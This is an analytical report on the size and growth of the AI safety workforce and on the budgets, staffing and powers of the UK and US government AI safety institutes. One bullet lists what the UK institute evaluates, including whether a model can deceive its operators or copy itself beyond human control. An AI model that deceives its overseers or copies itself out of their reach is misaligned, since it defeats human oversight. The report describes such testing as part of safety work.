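# Counting the AI safety workforce and the capacity of government AI safety institutes

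## What is counted, and why

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, policy specialists and officials who try to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. The two figures cited most often for its size are the roughly 1,100 people who worked in it in 2025 and the $10 million a year that the United States government gives its federal AI testing centre. Both figures are reasonable, but they depend heavily on what they include. The first counts full-time equivalents rather than individuals, and mostly leaves out people who work on safety for part of the week. The second leaves out a loan that brought the centre's funding to about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year.

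### People

A headcount is the number of people an organisation employs, whatever their hours. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time staff make one FTE. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (OECD, 2015), a handbook for measuring research and development, treats the two as separate measures. It also separates an organisation's employees from outside contributors, and researchers from technicians and support staff.

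Suppose an AI company has a team of ten engineers. Four of them spend half their time on safety, and the other six work only on product features. The number of "safety staff" on this team depends on the rule:

| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone on a team that does some safety work | 10 |
| Everyone who personally does some safety work | 4 |
| Full-time equivalents | 2 |
| Only people who work on safety full-time | 0 |

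All of these answers are honest. The FTE figure comes closest to measuring the amount of work done, but calculating it requires knowing how people divide their time, and outsiders rarely do. Someone counting from a company's website will probably get ten or zero.

The count also depends on which kinds of work are included. Technical AI safety research covers making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its designers want), interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it arrives at its outputs) and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and tends to do). AI governance work is policy research, advocacy and institution-building aimed at AI risk. The 1,100 figure consists of roughly 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in "non-technical AI safety", the estimate's term for governance work.

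Definitions of AI safety vary in breadth. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) uses a very broad working definition: the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. This definition includes a researcher who studies bias in hiring software, but a count limited to people who work on catastrophic risks would exclude her. If one of the four half-timers in the example spends her safety hours on bias, the narrower count reduces the team's total from 2 FTEs to 1.5. Technical and governance work also overlap. For example, a civil servant who tests a model and then briefs a minister on the result does both.

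All of these measure stock, the number of people working in the field at one time. Flow is the number who enter or leave in a year. A field of 1,000 people that gains 300 and loses 100 ends the year at 1,200, and so does a field that gains 210 and loses 10. But the second field has kept more of its experienced people, and the first needs many more training places to stay the same size. The two measures are easy to confuse when counting graduates of training programmes, because adding up several years of graduates gives a total flow, which equals a stock only if all of them still work in the field.

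### Institutes and regulators

A government AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. The two that attract the most attention have both changed names, so this report calls them "the UK institute" and "the US centre" throughout. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, also founded in 2023, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards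 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

When it set up its institute, the UK government gave it the job of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The early evaluations were to look at four things:

- whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon;
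- what it might do to society, for instance through manipulation or bias;
- how easily an attacker could defeat its safeguards;
- whether it showed abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that could put it beyond human control.

The findings go to ministers and officials, who are supposed to make better policy with them.

Running such a test takes a lot of labour. The think tank IFP, in a 2026 costing of the US centre's work, points out that a model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools or work through a long task. Testers therefore have to try several scaffolds before they can tell what the model can do. Then they have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or brute-forced it, and whether a failure came from a badly written question.

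Standards take up a larger share of the American centre's work. A standard here is an agreed written method, such as a way to test a model for a particular hazard, and companies are free to ignore it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the centre should concentrate on standards, MeriTalk reported. A Senate bill of February 2026 would have the centre work with industry on voluntary standards, assessment tools and testing, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

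A regulator can make companies do things. The Associated Press draws the comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre, CAISI, has such powers. The UK government wrote in its founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute's evaluations do not pass or fail models, and its access to models depended on pledges by the companies. In the United States, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

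Others can still act on the work. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind a House bill to establish the US centre in law, describes its evaluations as a toolbox for sectoral regulators, the agencies that each oversee one industry. But the results can fail to influence decisions, even in the centre's own department. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

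Road-safety and medicines regulators employ inspectors, lawyers and enforcement staff, whom an AI institute has little need for. Comparing staff numbers is therefore a poor way to judge whether an institute or a regulator is better equipped to test the products it is responsible for.

### Money

An annual budget is what a body may spend in one year. A multi-year settlement covers several years, so one has to divide it by the number of years to compare it with an annual budget. For example, £200 million over four years is £50 million a year. Governments also announce funding that is not quite either. In 2023 the UK government cited an initial £100 million investment in the taskforce that became its institute. It also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much.

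American figures need more care, because Congress normally deals with spending in two steps, authorisation and appropriation. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains both. An authorisation is a law that gives an agency the authority to act. It may name a sum for Congress to provide later, but it provides no money itself. An appropriation lets the agency commit and pay out Treasury funds for a stated purpose, usually within a stated period. The House and Senate treat any sum named in an authorisation as a ceiling on later appropriations, but only as a matter of congressional procedure. Congress can choose to exceed the ceiling, or to fund something that no current law authorises.

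The US centre is an example of how much authorised and appropriated funding can differ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, and the same amount in each of the two previous years. If the bill became law, the centre would still get no additional money until Congress appropriated it.

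The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. The centre's $10 million is therefore a maximum, and people who quote it as a fixed grant are misreading it.

A budget request does not bind Congress. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The slides do not explain why the starting figure is $1 million above the appropriation. For NIST as a whole, the administration requested $854 million, but the House did not follow that figure and its draft provided about $1.3 billion.

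One-off transfers cause the most trouble in comparisons. The loan to the US centre was $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology upgrades at federal agencies. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million to the 2026 appropriation for a total of $15 million. That total fairly describes what the centre had available in 2026, but it is a poor guide to the next year because the loan does not recur. Money from the fund may also have to be repaid. The agency that runs it set a minimum repayment of 50% for new investments in February 2024 and has given priority to full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

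The choice between $10 million and $15 million may also explain why two outlets compare the countries differently. The Associated Press puts the US centre's funding at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer puts the UK figure at almost six times the US one. Neither explains its calculation, but a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million is roughly eight times $10 million and a little under six times $15 million, so both may well be using the same UK figure.

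Proposals for new bodies also mix one-off and yearly costs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of running an enlarged US centre at $67–155 million a year, and the cost of setting it up at a further $155–275 million. Much of the set-up money would presumably go on the high-security computing facilities in the plan. Adding the two together would overstate the cost of every year after the first.

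### What people do with the counts

Advocates use these counts to argue that the field is neglected, meaning that so few people work on the problem that one more researcher, or one more million dollars, would make an unusually large difference. How persuasive the argument is depends heavily on the comparison chosen. The UK alone had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, over 600 times the estimate for AI safety worldwide. But the green total covers a whole industry, while the AI safety total covers mainly researchers and policy staff. A count of climate researchers would be a fairer comparison, and the gap would certainly be smaller. IFP makes a similar comparison with money, calculating that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget as the UK does. But the cost of testing a model doesn't depend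 on the size of a government's budget, and IFP's own estimate of what the centre needs is $84 million.

People who plan training and hiring need different numbers from advocates. They need to know how many more people of each kind are required and how quickly current staff leave, so a worldwide total is not much use to them. Kratsios told the House science committee that testing experts could easily earn more in private companies, and that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. When stays are short, the rate of hiring and departures matters as much as headcount. A team of 40 on two-year tours has to hire 20 people every year to stay at 40. Planners also have to convert between headcount and budgets. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical FTE at the US centre at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people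 for a year, with nothing left for computing.

Funders and governments can also use a count as a milestone, a number of staff or a level of spending to reach by a certain date. This use depends most on the definitions, since the company in the example could raise its safety staff from zero to ten by changing the counting rule. Setting a milestone also requires some idea of how much is enough, and even the centre's supporters in Congress are unsure of that. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to put that sum in his bill but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop.

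## Counting researchers organisation by organisation

The figure of 1,100 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which updates the total of about 400 in his *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). He posted both counts on forums that many people in the field read. Some commenters worked at the organisations he was counting, so their corrections are some of the best evidence of the counts' accuracy.

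McAleese lists organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many full-time equivalents each one has, and adds up the estimates. The list depends on which organisations he finds, and he describes each 2025 estimate as "an intuitive guess" from public information.

### The 2022 count

In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. This excludes work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. His definition of a researcher was broader, and included engineers and analysts as well as scientists. His non-technical category includes governance and "meta-level" work, a label he gave to his own post.

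He used four kinds of source, which he ranked from most to least reliable:

1. web pages that list an organisation's researchers;
2. people who work there;
3. the number of different authors on its safety papers and forum posts;
4. LinkedIn's figures for its employees.

He used these to make a best guess for each organisation, with a range he was 95% confident contained the true number. For DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he guessed 20 technical researchers, with a range of 5 to 60. For Anthropic he guessed 15, with a range of 5 to 40, and marked his confidence as low.

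The best guesses add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. The rounding adds 37 people, or about 10%, to the combined total.

His range for the technical total is 99 to 558. He got it by adding up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds, which makes the range too wide if the errors are independent. The true total could only be as low as 99 if nearly every guess in the table were badly too high at once. With independent errors, the usual approximation is to square the distance between each best guess and its bound, add the squares, and take the square root. On the low side this gives

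√(65² + 20² + 15² + 15² + …) ≈ 74,

and on the high side about 97. The range then shrinks to roughly 200 to 375.

But the errors are probably not independent. McAleese made every guess using the same idea of what safety work is, and if he applied it too narrowly at DeepMind, he probably did so at OpenAI as well. Neither version of the range allows for organisations he had never heard of. He said that the true figures could be higher because he had probably missed some groups.

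The 65 in the formula comes from a row called "Other", which accounts for 80 of the 277 people. McAleese originally had a row for the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, based on the number of people who posted there. A commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that four or five of the year's top authors already worked at organisations elsewhere in the table. McAleese then went through everyone who had posted in the previous six months and kept those who did not work at a listed organisation, including independent researchers, trainees and graduate students. The 2025 tables have no such row, so the two counts cover slightly different populations.

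He also compared his result with earlier estimates. One forum post from 2022 had put the number of technical researchers at 100–200, and another at about 150. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated 300 people, with a range of 100 to 1,500. Benjamin Todd, who had suggested about 100 on Twitter, commented that he had since raised his estimate to 300 technical researchers, though he thought this was more likely to be too high than too low.

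This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The 80,000 Hours figure covers everyone working on existential risk from AI, so it should be compared with McAleese's 400, not his 300. The figure also relied on a database called AI Watch, which another commenter found was missing several well-known researchers and organisations.

### The 2025 count

For the 2025 analysis, McAleese found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He based his guess for each organisation on its team page, LinkedIn profile and published work, and this time gave no ranges.

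His technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs. Three of them had closed or stopped technical research by 2025, which leaves 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. His non-technical list has 49 organisations with 500 FTEs.

The tables in the post do not fully match these totals. The technical table has 69 rows, one fewer than the count in the text, although they add up to 629. The non-technical table is an older version with 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. These differences are too small to affect the headline figure, but any breakdown of the non-technical total has to use the older table.

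These are the organisations with 20 or more FTEs:

| Technical | FTEs | Non-technical | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| METR | 31 | UK institute | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Apart Research | 30 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 20 |
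| Goodfire | 29 | Epoch AI | 20 |
| MATS | 20 | Pause AI | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | | |

Government bodies top both the technical and non-technical lists. The UK institute has 75 FTEs across the two, making it the largest employer in the dataset, ahead of every AI company. The US centre has 10 FTEs on the non-technical list and none on the technical one, even though it tests models. Moving its staff to the technical list would change the split between technical and governance work but not the total.

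Of the 66 active technical organisations in the table, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, and those 38 together account for about a fifth of the total FTEs. The ten largest account for nearly half.

McAleese gives each organisation a single research category. He says the three largest categories, by organisations and by FTEs, are miscellaneous technical research, LLM safety (work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots) and interpretability. For organisations this is right. But the FTEs in his own table give a different order:

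| Category | Active organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| LLM safety | 14 | 82 |

Evaluations rank third because the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research are all large. METR and Apollo are non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

Giving each organisation one category also distorts these figures. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability as only one of thirteen safety teams at the company. Some of the others, such as trust and safety, probably fall outside McAleese's definition, but 40 people across thirteen teams would average about three per team, which suggests that 40 is too low.

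### What the commenters corrected

The clearest errors concern individual organisations:

| Entry | McAleese's figure | Commenters' view | Figure now in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2022) | 10 | about 3, or at least 5 | 4 |
| Leverhulme Centre (2022) | 10 | a few at most | 4 |
| Apart Research (2025) | 10 and 40 | listed twice | 30 |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | 30 | 40 or more | 30 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (2025) | 10 | about 18 | 10 |
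| Leverhulme Centre (2025) | 25 | about a quarter of that | 25 |

Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, was listed twice by mistake. A commenter wondered whether the two rows were meant to separate the core team from volunteers at its hackathons. McAleese replied that they were not, and that he would remove the duplicate. The table now has one row for Apart Research, with 30 FTEs, which matches neither of the original figures.

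Outsiders struggled to count the staff of even a small organisation like Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. One commenter had heard that it had about three FTEs, while another, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought it had at least five. McAleese cut his figure from 10 to 4.

Large organisations raise a different problem, because much of their work has nothing to do with safety. One commenter was surprised at how few researchers the 2025 count listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese said he had based his estimates on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating companies that had grown so quickly, and said the true figure could be a good deal higher if it included staff who work on safety some of the time.

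By contrast, McAleese overcounted the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge-based institute that studies the ethics and social effects of AI. In 2022 a commenter persuaded him that few of its researchers worked on AI safety, and he eventually cut its entry from 10 to 4. In 2025 he listed 25, and someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each non-technical organisation and could lower this one. The error probably recurred because the post does not set out a rule for what counts.

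An organisation-by-organisation count can give a reasonable total even when many of its entries are wrong, because errors in both directions partly cancel. If McAleese adopted the commenters' figures for DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Leverhulme Centre, the first two would add 18 FTEs and the third would remove about 19, so the combined total would hardly change. In 2022, he deleted two non-technical organisations that had no full-time researchers, cut several others, added Rethink Priorities with eight people, and doubled his entries for OpenAI and DeepMind, yet the non-technical total fell only from 93 to 86.

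Missing organisations don't cancel out in this way, because they can only lower the total. One commenter on the 2025 count thought that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese said he had never come across the ones the commenter named and would work on including them. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI added that the list also left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation with that label. He suggested describing the result as the number of people working at AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that he had measured this, and said he was using it as a proxy for the size of the field. The suggested description is more accurate, and people who cite the 1,100 figure should probably use it.

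Another commenter estimated that the current figure could be 50–100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604. The commenter based this on the 2025 dataset giving higher figures for past years than the 2022 one did. The estimate for 2016, for example, had risen from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. If McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing many now. But McAleese pointed out that he had also changed how he estimates past staff numbers. The new method assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, which raises the early figures without any new discoveries. I still think an undercount is probably the larger error, but its size can't be estimated from this argument.

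### How much a few large employers matter

The uncertainty over the big AI companies looks as though it could undermine the whole estimate. The dataset gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, for a total of 85. This is 14% of the 604. If the true number at these companies is *k* times McAleese's figure, the total rises by 14% × (*k* − 1):

| Change to the technical count | New total | Increase |
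|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind at 40 instead of 30 | 614 | 2% |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubled | 674 | 12% |
| All three companies doubled | 689 | 14% |
| All three companies tripled | 774 | 28% |

Doubling all three companies' counts would raise the technical total only from roughly 600 to roughly 700. For the total to double, the companies would together need about 690 safety researchers, eight times McAleese's figure. So if his only mistake was missing some people on safety teams, the corrected total could still be used to argue that the field is small.

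Missing small organisations could affect the total just as much. The median active organisation in the technical table has five FTEs. If 36 organisations of that size were missing, they would add 180 FTEs, more than twice what doubling the figures for the three companies would add. This is only an illustration, since the organisations McAleese overlooked may well be smaller than those he found, or may do safety work only some of the time. His non-technical list has grown by four organisations but only 11 FTEs since he first published it.

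Changing the definition could have a far bigger effect than either. Arb Research counts by research agenda instead of by employer, and gives a rough range for how many people work on each. For "unlearning", removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, its range is 10–50 FTEs. For "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models to behave as their developers want, it estimates more than 500 "in some sense", mainly on the teams that refine models after their initial training. If all of them counted as safety researchers, the technical total could nearly double.

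Arb's figures don't give a reliable alternative total, however, because a researcher who works on two agendas could appear under both, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The figures do show that the headcount for the big companies depends mostly on whether making a commercial model behave well is classed as safety research, which a better search of LinkedIn will not settle.

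### Is there a count for 2026?

Neither McAleese nor anyone else seems to have published such a count for 2026. The closest thing is a guess in the comments on *PSA*, a short, two-author forum post from June 2026. *PSA* argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). It names only the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals.

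One commenter thought this was much too narrow. He included research on supervising AI systems, understanding how they generalise from their training, and interpreting their internals, because he expected many of the lessons to carry over to more powerful systems. On that basis he guessed that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work.

The guess came with no list or method. It is compatible with McAleese's 604, which also includes people who test models for dangerous abilities and others whose work is not directly about alignment. But "a few hundred" could mean 200 or 500, so it cannot show whether the field has grown since September 2025.

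## How fast the number has grown

There is no full count for 2026, so estimates of the field's growth depend on McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 and his reconstruction of earlier years. Growth rates drawn from these figures range from 21% to 71% a year. Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about the past, and his tables are detailed enough to narrow it.

If a field goes from N₀ people to N₁ in *t* years, its compound annual growth rate is

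g = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/t) − 1,

and at a steady rate it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The first three rows below are the rates that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for 2010 to 2025. The others apply the formula to the published totals.

| Measure | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, fitted curve | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Technical organisations, fitted curve | 24% | 3.2 years |
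| Non-technical FTEs and organisations, fitted line | about 30% | not constant |
| Technical FTEs, 300 to 600 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Non-technical FTEs, 100 to 500 | 71% | 1.3 years |
| All FTEs, 400 to 1,100 | 40% | 2.1 years |

Rounding alone changes the growth rates in the lower rows by several percentage points. McAleese's unrounded guesses for 2022 (277 technical and 86 non-technical) give annual growth of 30% for technical work, 80% for non-technical work, and 45% for the whole field.

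McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, so the 30% in the third row is not a constant growth rate. A line from 10 people in 2010 to 500 in 2025 adds about 33 people a year, which is growth of over 300% in the first year and 7% in the last. The 30% is probably the compound annual rate between those two endpoints, which works out at almost exactly that. All 10 people at the start are at DeepMind, because the dataset counts the company's present governance staff from its founding year.

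### Backcasting

McAleese estimated the size of the field in 2010 and 2020 from each organisation's current staff numbers and founding date, a method called backcasting. In 2025 he assumed that every organisation had been its current size since its founding. In 2022 he had assumed that each one grew linearly, which he later described as starting from one person.

The choice matters a great deal. Take three organisations, founded in 2015, 2020 and 2023, that now have 10, 20 and 30 staff:

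| Founded | Staff in 2025 | Staff in 2020, if always at present size | Staff in 2020, if growing from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2020 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 2023 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 6.5 |

Going from 30 to 60 in five years is growth of 15% a year. Going from 6.5 to 60 is 56%. Both calculations use the same founding dates and the same present-day staff. (The 2022 post itself has organisations growing from zero people, which would raise the 56% to 64%.)

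The same thing happens with the real data. Applying each method to the technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives:

| Year | FTEs, always at present size | FTEs, growing from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Annual growth, 2020–2025 | 31% | 50% |

Even the present-size method gives growth of 31% a year since 2020, compared with only about 12% a year from 2010 to 2020. The fitted rate of 21% covers 2010 to 2025, so it averages a slow decade with five much faster years and understates current growth.

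Assuming growth from one person looks more realistic for the early years. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high, and gave the example of DeepMind, where the dataset lists 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards.

By 2022, though, assuming that organisations grew from one person gives too low a total. It puts 158 FTEs at the organisations on the 2025 list, but McAleese counted 197 that year at a shorter list of named organisations. As he pointed out, the assumption works badly for organisations that expand quickly and then level off. The figure of 386, which uses organisations' present sizes, is probably too high, since it gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers in 2022, whereas he guessed 15 at the time.

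Present-size backcasting also can't show hiring at existing organisations, because it applies each organisation's current headcount to earlier years too. The total rises only when someone founds a new organisation. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked whether the curve had started to flatten in 2025. McAleese correctly replied that it was only September, so the year's later foundings were missing, but the method's failure to show hiring is a bigger problem. The dataset has five technical organisations founded in 2025, with 24 FTEs, against 15 founded in 2024, with 83. The curve would have flattened just as much if every older organisation had doubled its staff during 2025.

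### A longer list

A second bias works in the opposite direction and affects the simple comparison of totals. If McAleese overlooked an organisation in 2022 and found it in 2025, all of its staff look like growth. His tables show how often this happened:

| FTEs in 2025 at organisations that | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| were on the 2022 list | 223 (197 in 2022) | 166 (76 in 2022) |
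| existed in 2022 but were not on the list | 143 | 128 |
| began after 2022 | 238 | 195 |

The non-technical column uses the older table, which totals 489. The organisations missing from the 2022 list include the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which now has 20 FTEs, and two institutes that study AI's effects on society, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and AI Now in the United States, which have 15 each. McAleese may have left them out because the 2022 definition was narrower.

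A fair comparison has to include the overlooked organisations in both years. Nobody knows how many people they had in 2022, but the two backcasting methods give a plausible range: 52 to 143 technical FTEs and 61 to 128 non-technical ones. Adding these to the staff that McAleese did count in 2022, and leaving out his "Other" rows because the 2025 tables have no equivalent, gives:

| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Annual growth |
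|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 249–340 | 604 | 21–34% |
| Non-technical | 137–204 | 489 | 34–53% |
| Both | 386–544 | 1,093 | 26–41% |

The 26% growth figure for technical work is near the middle of its range, so the simple calculation happens to be about right. The 71% for non-technical work is far too high. The 40% for the whole field is possible only if the overlooked organisations were very small in 2022. Growth of roughly a third a year is a better summary, and at that rate the workforce doubles in about two and a half years.

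These ranges cover only the uncertainty about overlooked organisations. They depend on McAleese's other guesses being correct, including the disputed increase in the Leverhulme Centre's entry from 4 to 25. That increase accounts for nearly a quarter of the apparent growth at non-technical organisations on the 2022 list.

McAleese also found that the number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar had risen from 45 to over 300 since 2022, or about 88% a year. This suggests that governance work has grown faster than technical work, although one commenter on the 2025 post thought it had grown more slowly, even in the past three years. Researchers choose these tags themselves, so part of the rise probably comes from academics relabelling work they already did.

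Most of the growth came from new organisations. The technical groups on the 2022 list added only 26 FTEs between them in three years, partly because three of them had closed or stopped technical research. Three government bodies, the UK institute, the European AI Office and the US centre, have 135 of the 433 FTEs at organisations that began after 2022. A government can create a large institute within a year but is unlikely to do so every year, so this part of the growth may slow.

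If the whole field kept growing at 26–41%, it would have had about 1,400 to 1,550 FTEs by September 2026. This is an extrapolation from two rough counts, so it leaves out whatever they missed.

### Do past revisions show an undercount?

McAleese's upward revisions for earlier years came almost entirely from a change in backcasting method, so they don't support the commenter's inference that the 2025 count might be 50–100% too low. If every organisation grew from one person, the 2022 list gives about 31 researchers in 2016 and the 2025 list gives about 34. If every organisation instead started at its present size, the 2025 list gives 108.

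The overlooked organisations are better evidence. They had 52 to 143 FTEs in 2022, which would have added 19% to 52% to that year's technical total of 277. If the 2025 count missed the same share, the true figure would be about 720 to 920 instead of 604. That range is probably too high, because some people at the overlooked organisations were already in the 2022 "Other" row and McAleese searched more thoroughly the second time. But the 2025 count also leaves out independent researchers unless he listed them by name.

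### How the 2022 forecast did

In 2022 McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers was growing by 28% a year and would reach 1,000 by about 2028. His model gave 484 for 2025, but he counted 604, so the forecast was 20% too low.

The forecast was too low mainly because its model started from a separately prepared table of 237 people, which left out several organisations included in the main count of 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 gives 581 in 2025, only 4% below the later count. But the later count also includes 143 FTEs at organisations that the earlier one had overlooked, which is more than the whole gap of 120 between the original forecast and the later count. The match is therefore weaker evidence for 28% than it appears, though the rate is within the 21–34% range.

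His forecast for organisations was much less accurate. He expected their number to double from about 20 to 40 by 2029, but according to the 2025 list, 39 already existed by the end of 2022.

At 21% a year, technical work would pass 1,000 FTEs in the first half of 2028. At 34% it would do so in mid-2027.

### Compared with the AI companies

Whether safety research is keeping up depends on how fast AI companies are hiring people to make their systems more capable. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared the 21% growth in technical safety with growth of "more like 30-40% per year" in capabilities research. As evidence, the commenter said that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine-learning papers published each year had roughly doubled every two years.

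These figures imply different growth rates. Doubling every two years is 41% a year, but a tenfold increase over about four years is 78% a year. The papers cover a whole research field, while OpenAI is one of its fastest-growing employers.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) estimated that staff numbers were growing by a factor of 2.0 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. Most of the data came from market research firms, which do not always explain how they collect it. Media reports gave growth factors of 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. The firms' figures for OpenAI look too high. They put its staff at about 7,400 in 2025, but Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports an expansion from roughly 4,500 to 8,000 by the end of 2026.

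Newer figures show no slowdown:

| Company | Earlier staff | Later staff | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 (start of 2023) | 5,300 (September 2026) | about 200% |
| Anthropic | 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) | about 170% |
| OpenAI | 375 (February 2023) | 4,500 (2026) | over 100% |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The later Anthropic figures come from the company's registration filing for a stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic added about 4,400 people in 21 months, four times the 1,100 that McAleese counted in the whole safety field.

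Total staff is a poor measure of capabilities research because it includes salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers. Anthropic's technical departments made up 56% of its staff in 2026, down from 61% a year earlier, according to The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian summary of a company report. If the share fell that much in a typical year, 170% growth in all staff would mean nearly 150% growth in technical staff, so technical staff would still more than double each year.

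Hiring also doesn't account for all the extra labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the source of those percentages, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Safety researchers can use agents too, so it is unclear how much this widens the gap.

The commenter was right that the AI safety field is growing more slowly than the leading companies, though the comparison with 21% understated the field's growth. The field is growing by roughly a third a year, which is a little slower than DeepMind or the output of machine-learning papers, and much slower than OpenAI or Anthropic.

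The contrast is sharper inside the companies, where McAleese's counts of technical safety staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 55 in 2022 and 85 in 2025, growth of 16% a year. Either the companies expanded safety research far more slowly than the rest of their work, or he missed a growing share of their safety researchers.

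## Company staff, academics and trainees that the main count misses

McAleese's total of 1,100 leaves out some people who do safety work. He gave the example of a researcher who thinks of herself as working on language models and divides her time between running benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. She may do half an FTE of safety work. Nobody knows how many people like her there are. Company staff lists, research papers and training programmes each give some idea, but none measures the same thing as McAleese's total.

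### Safety staff at the AI companies

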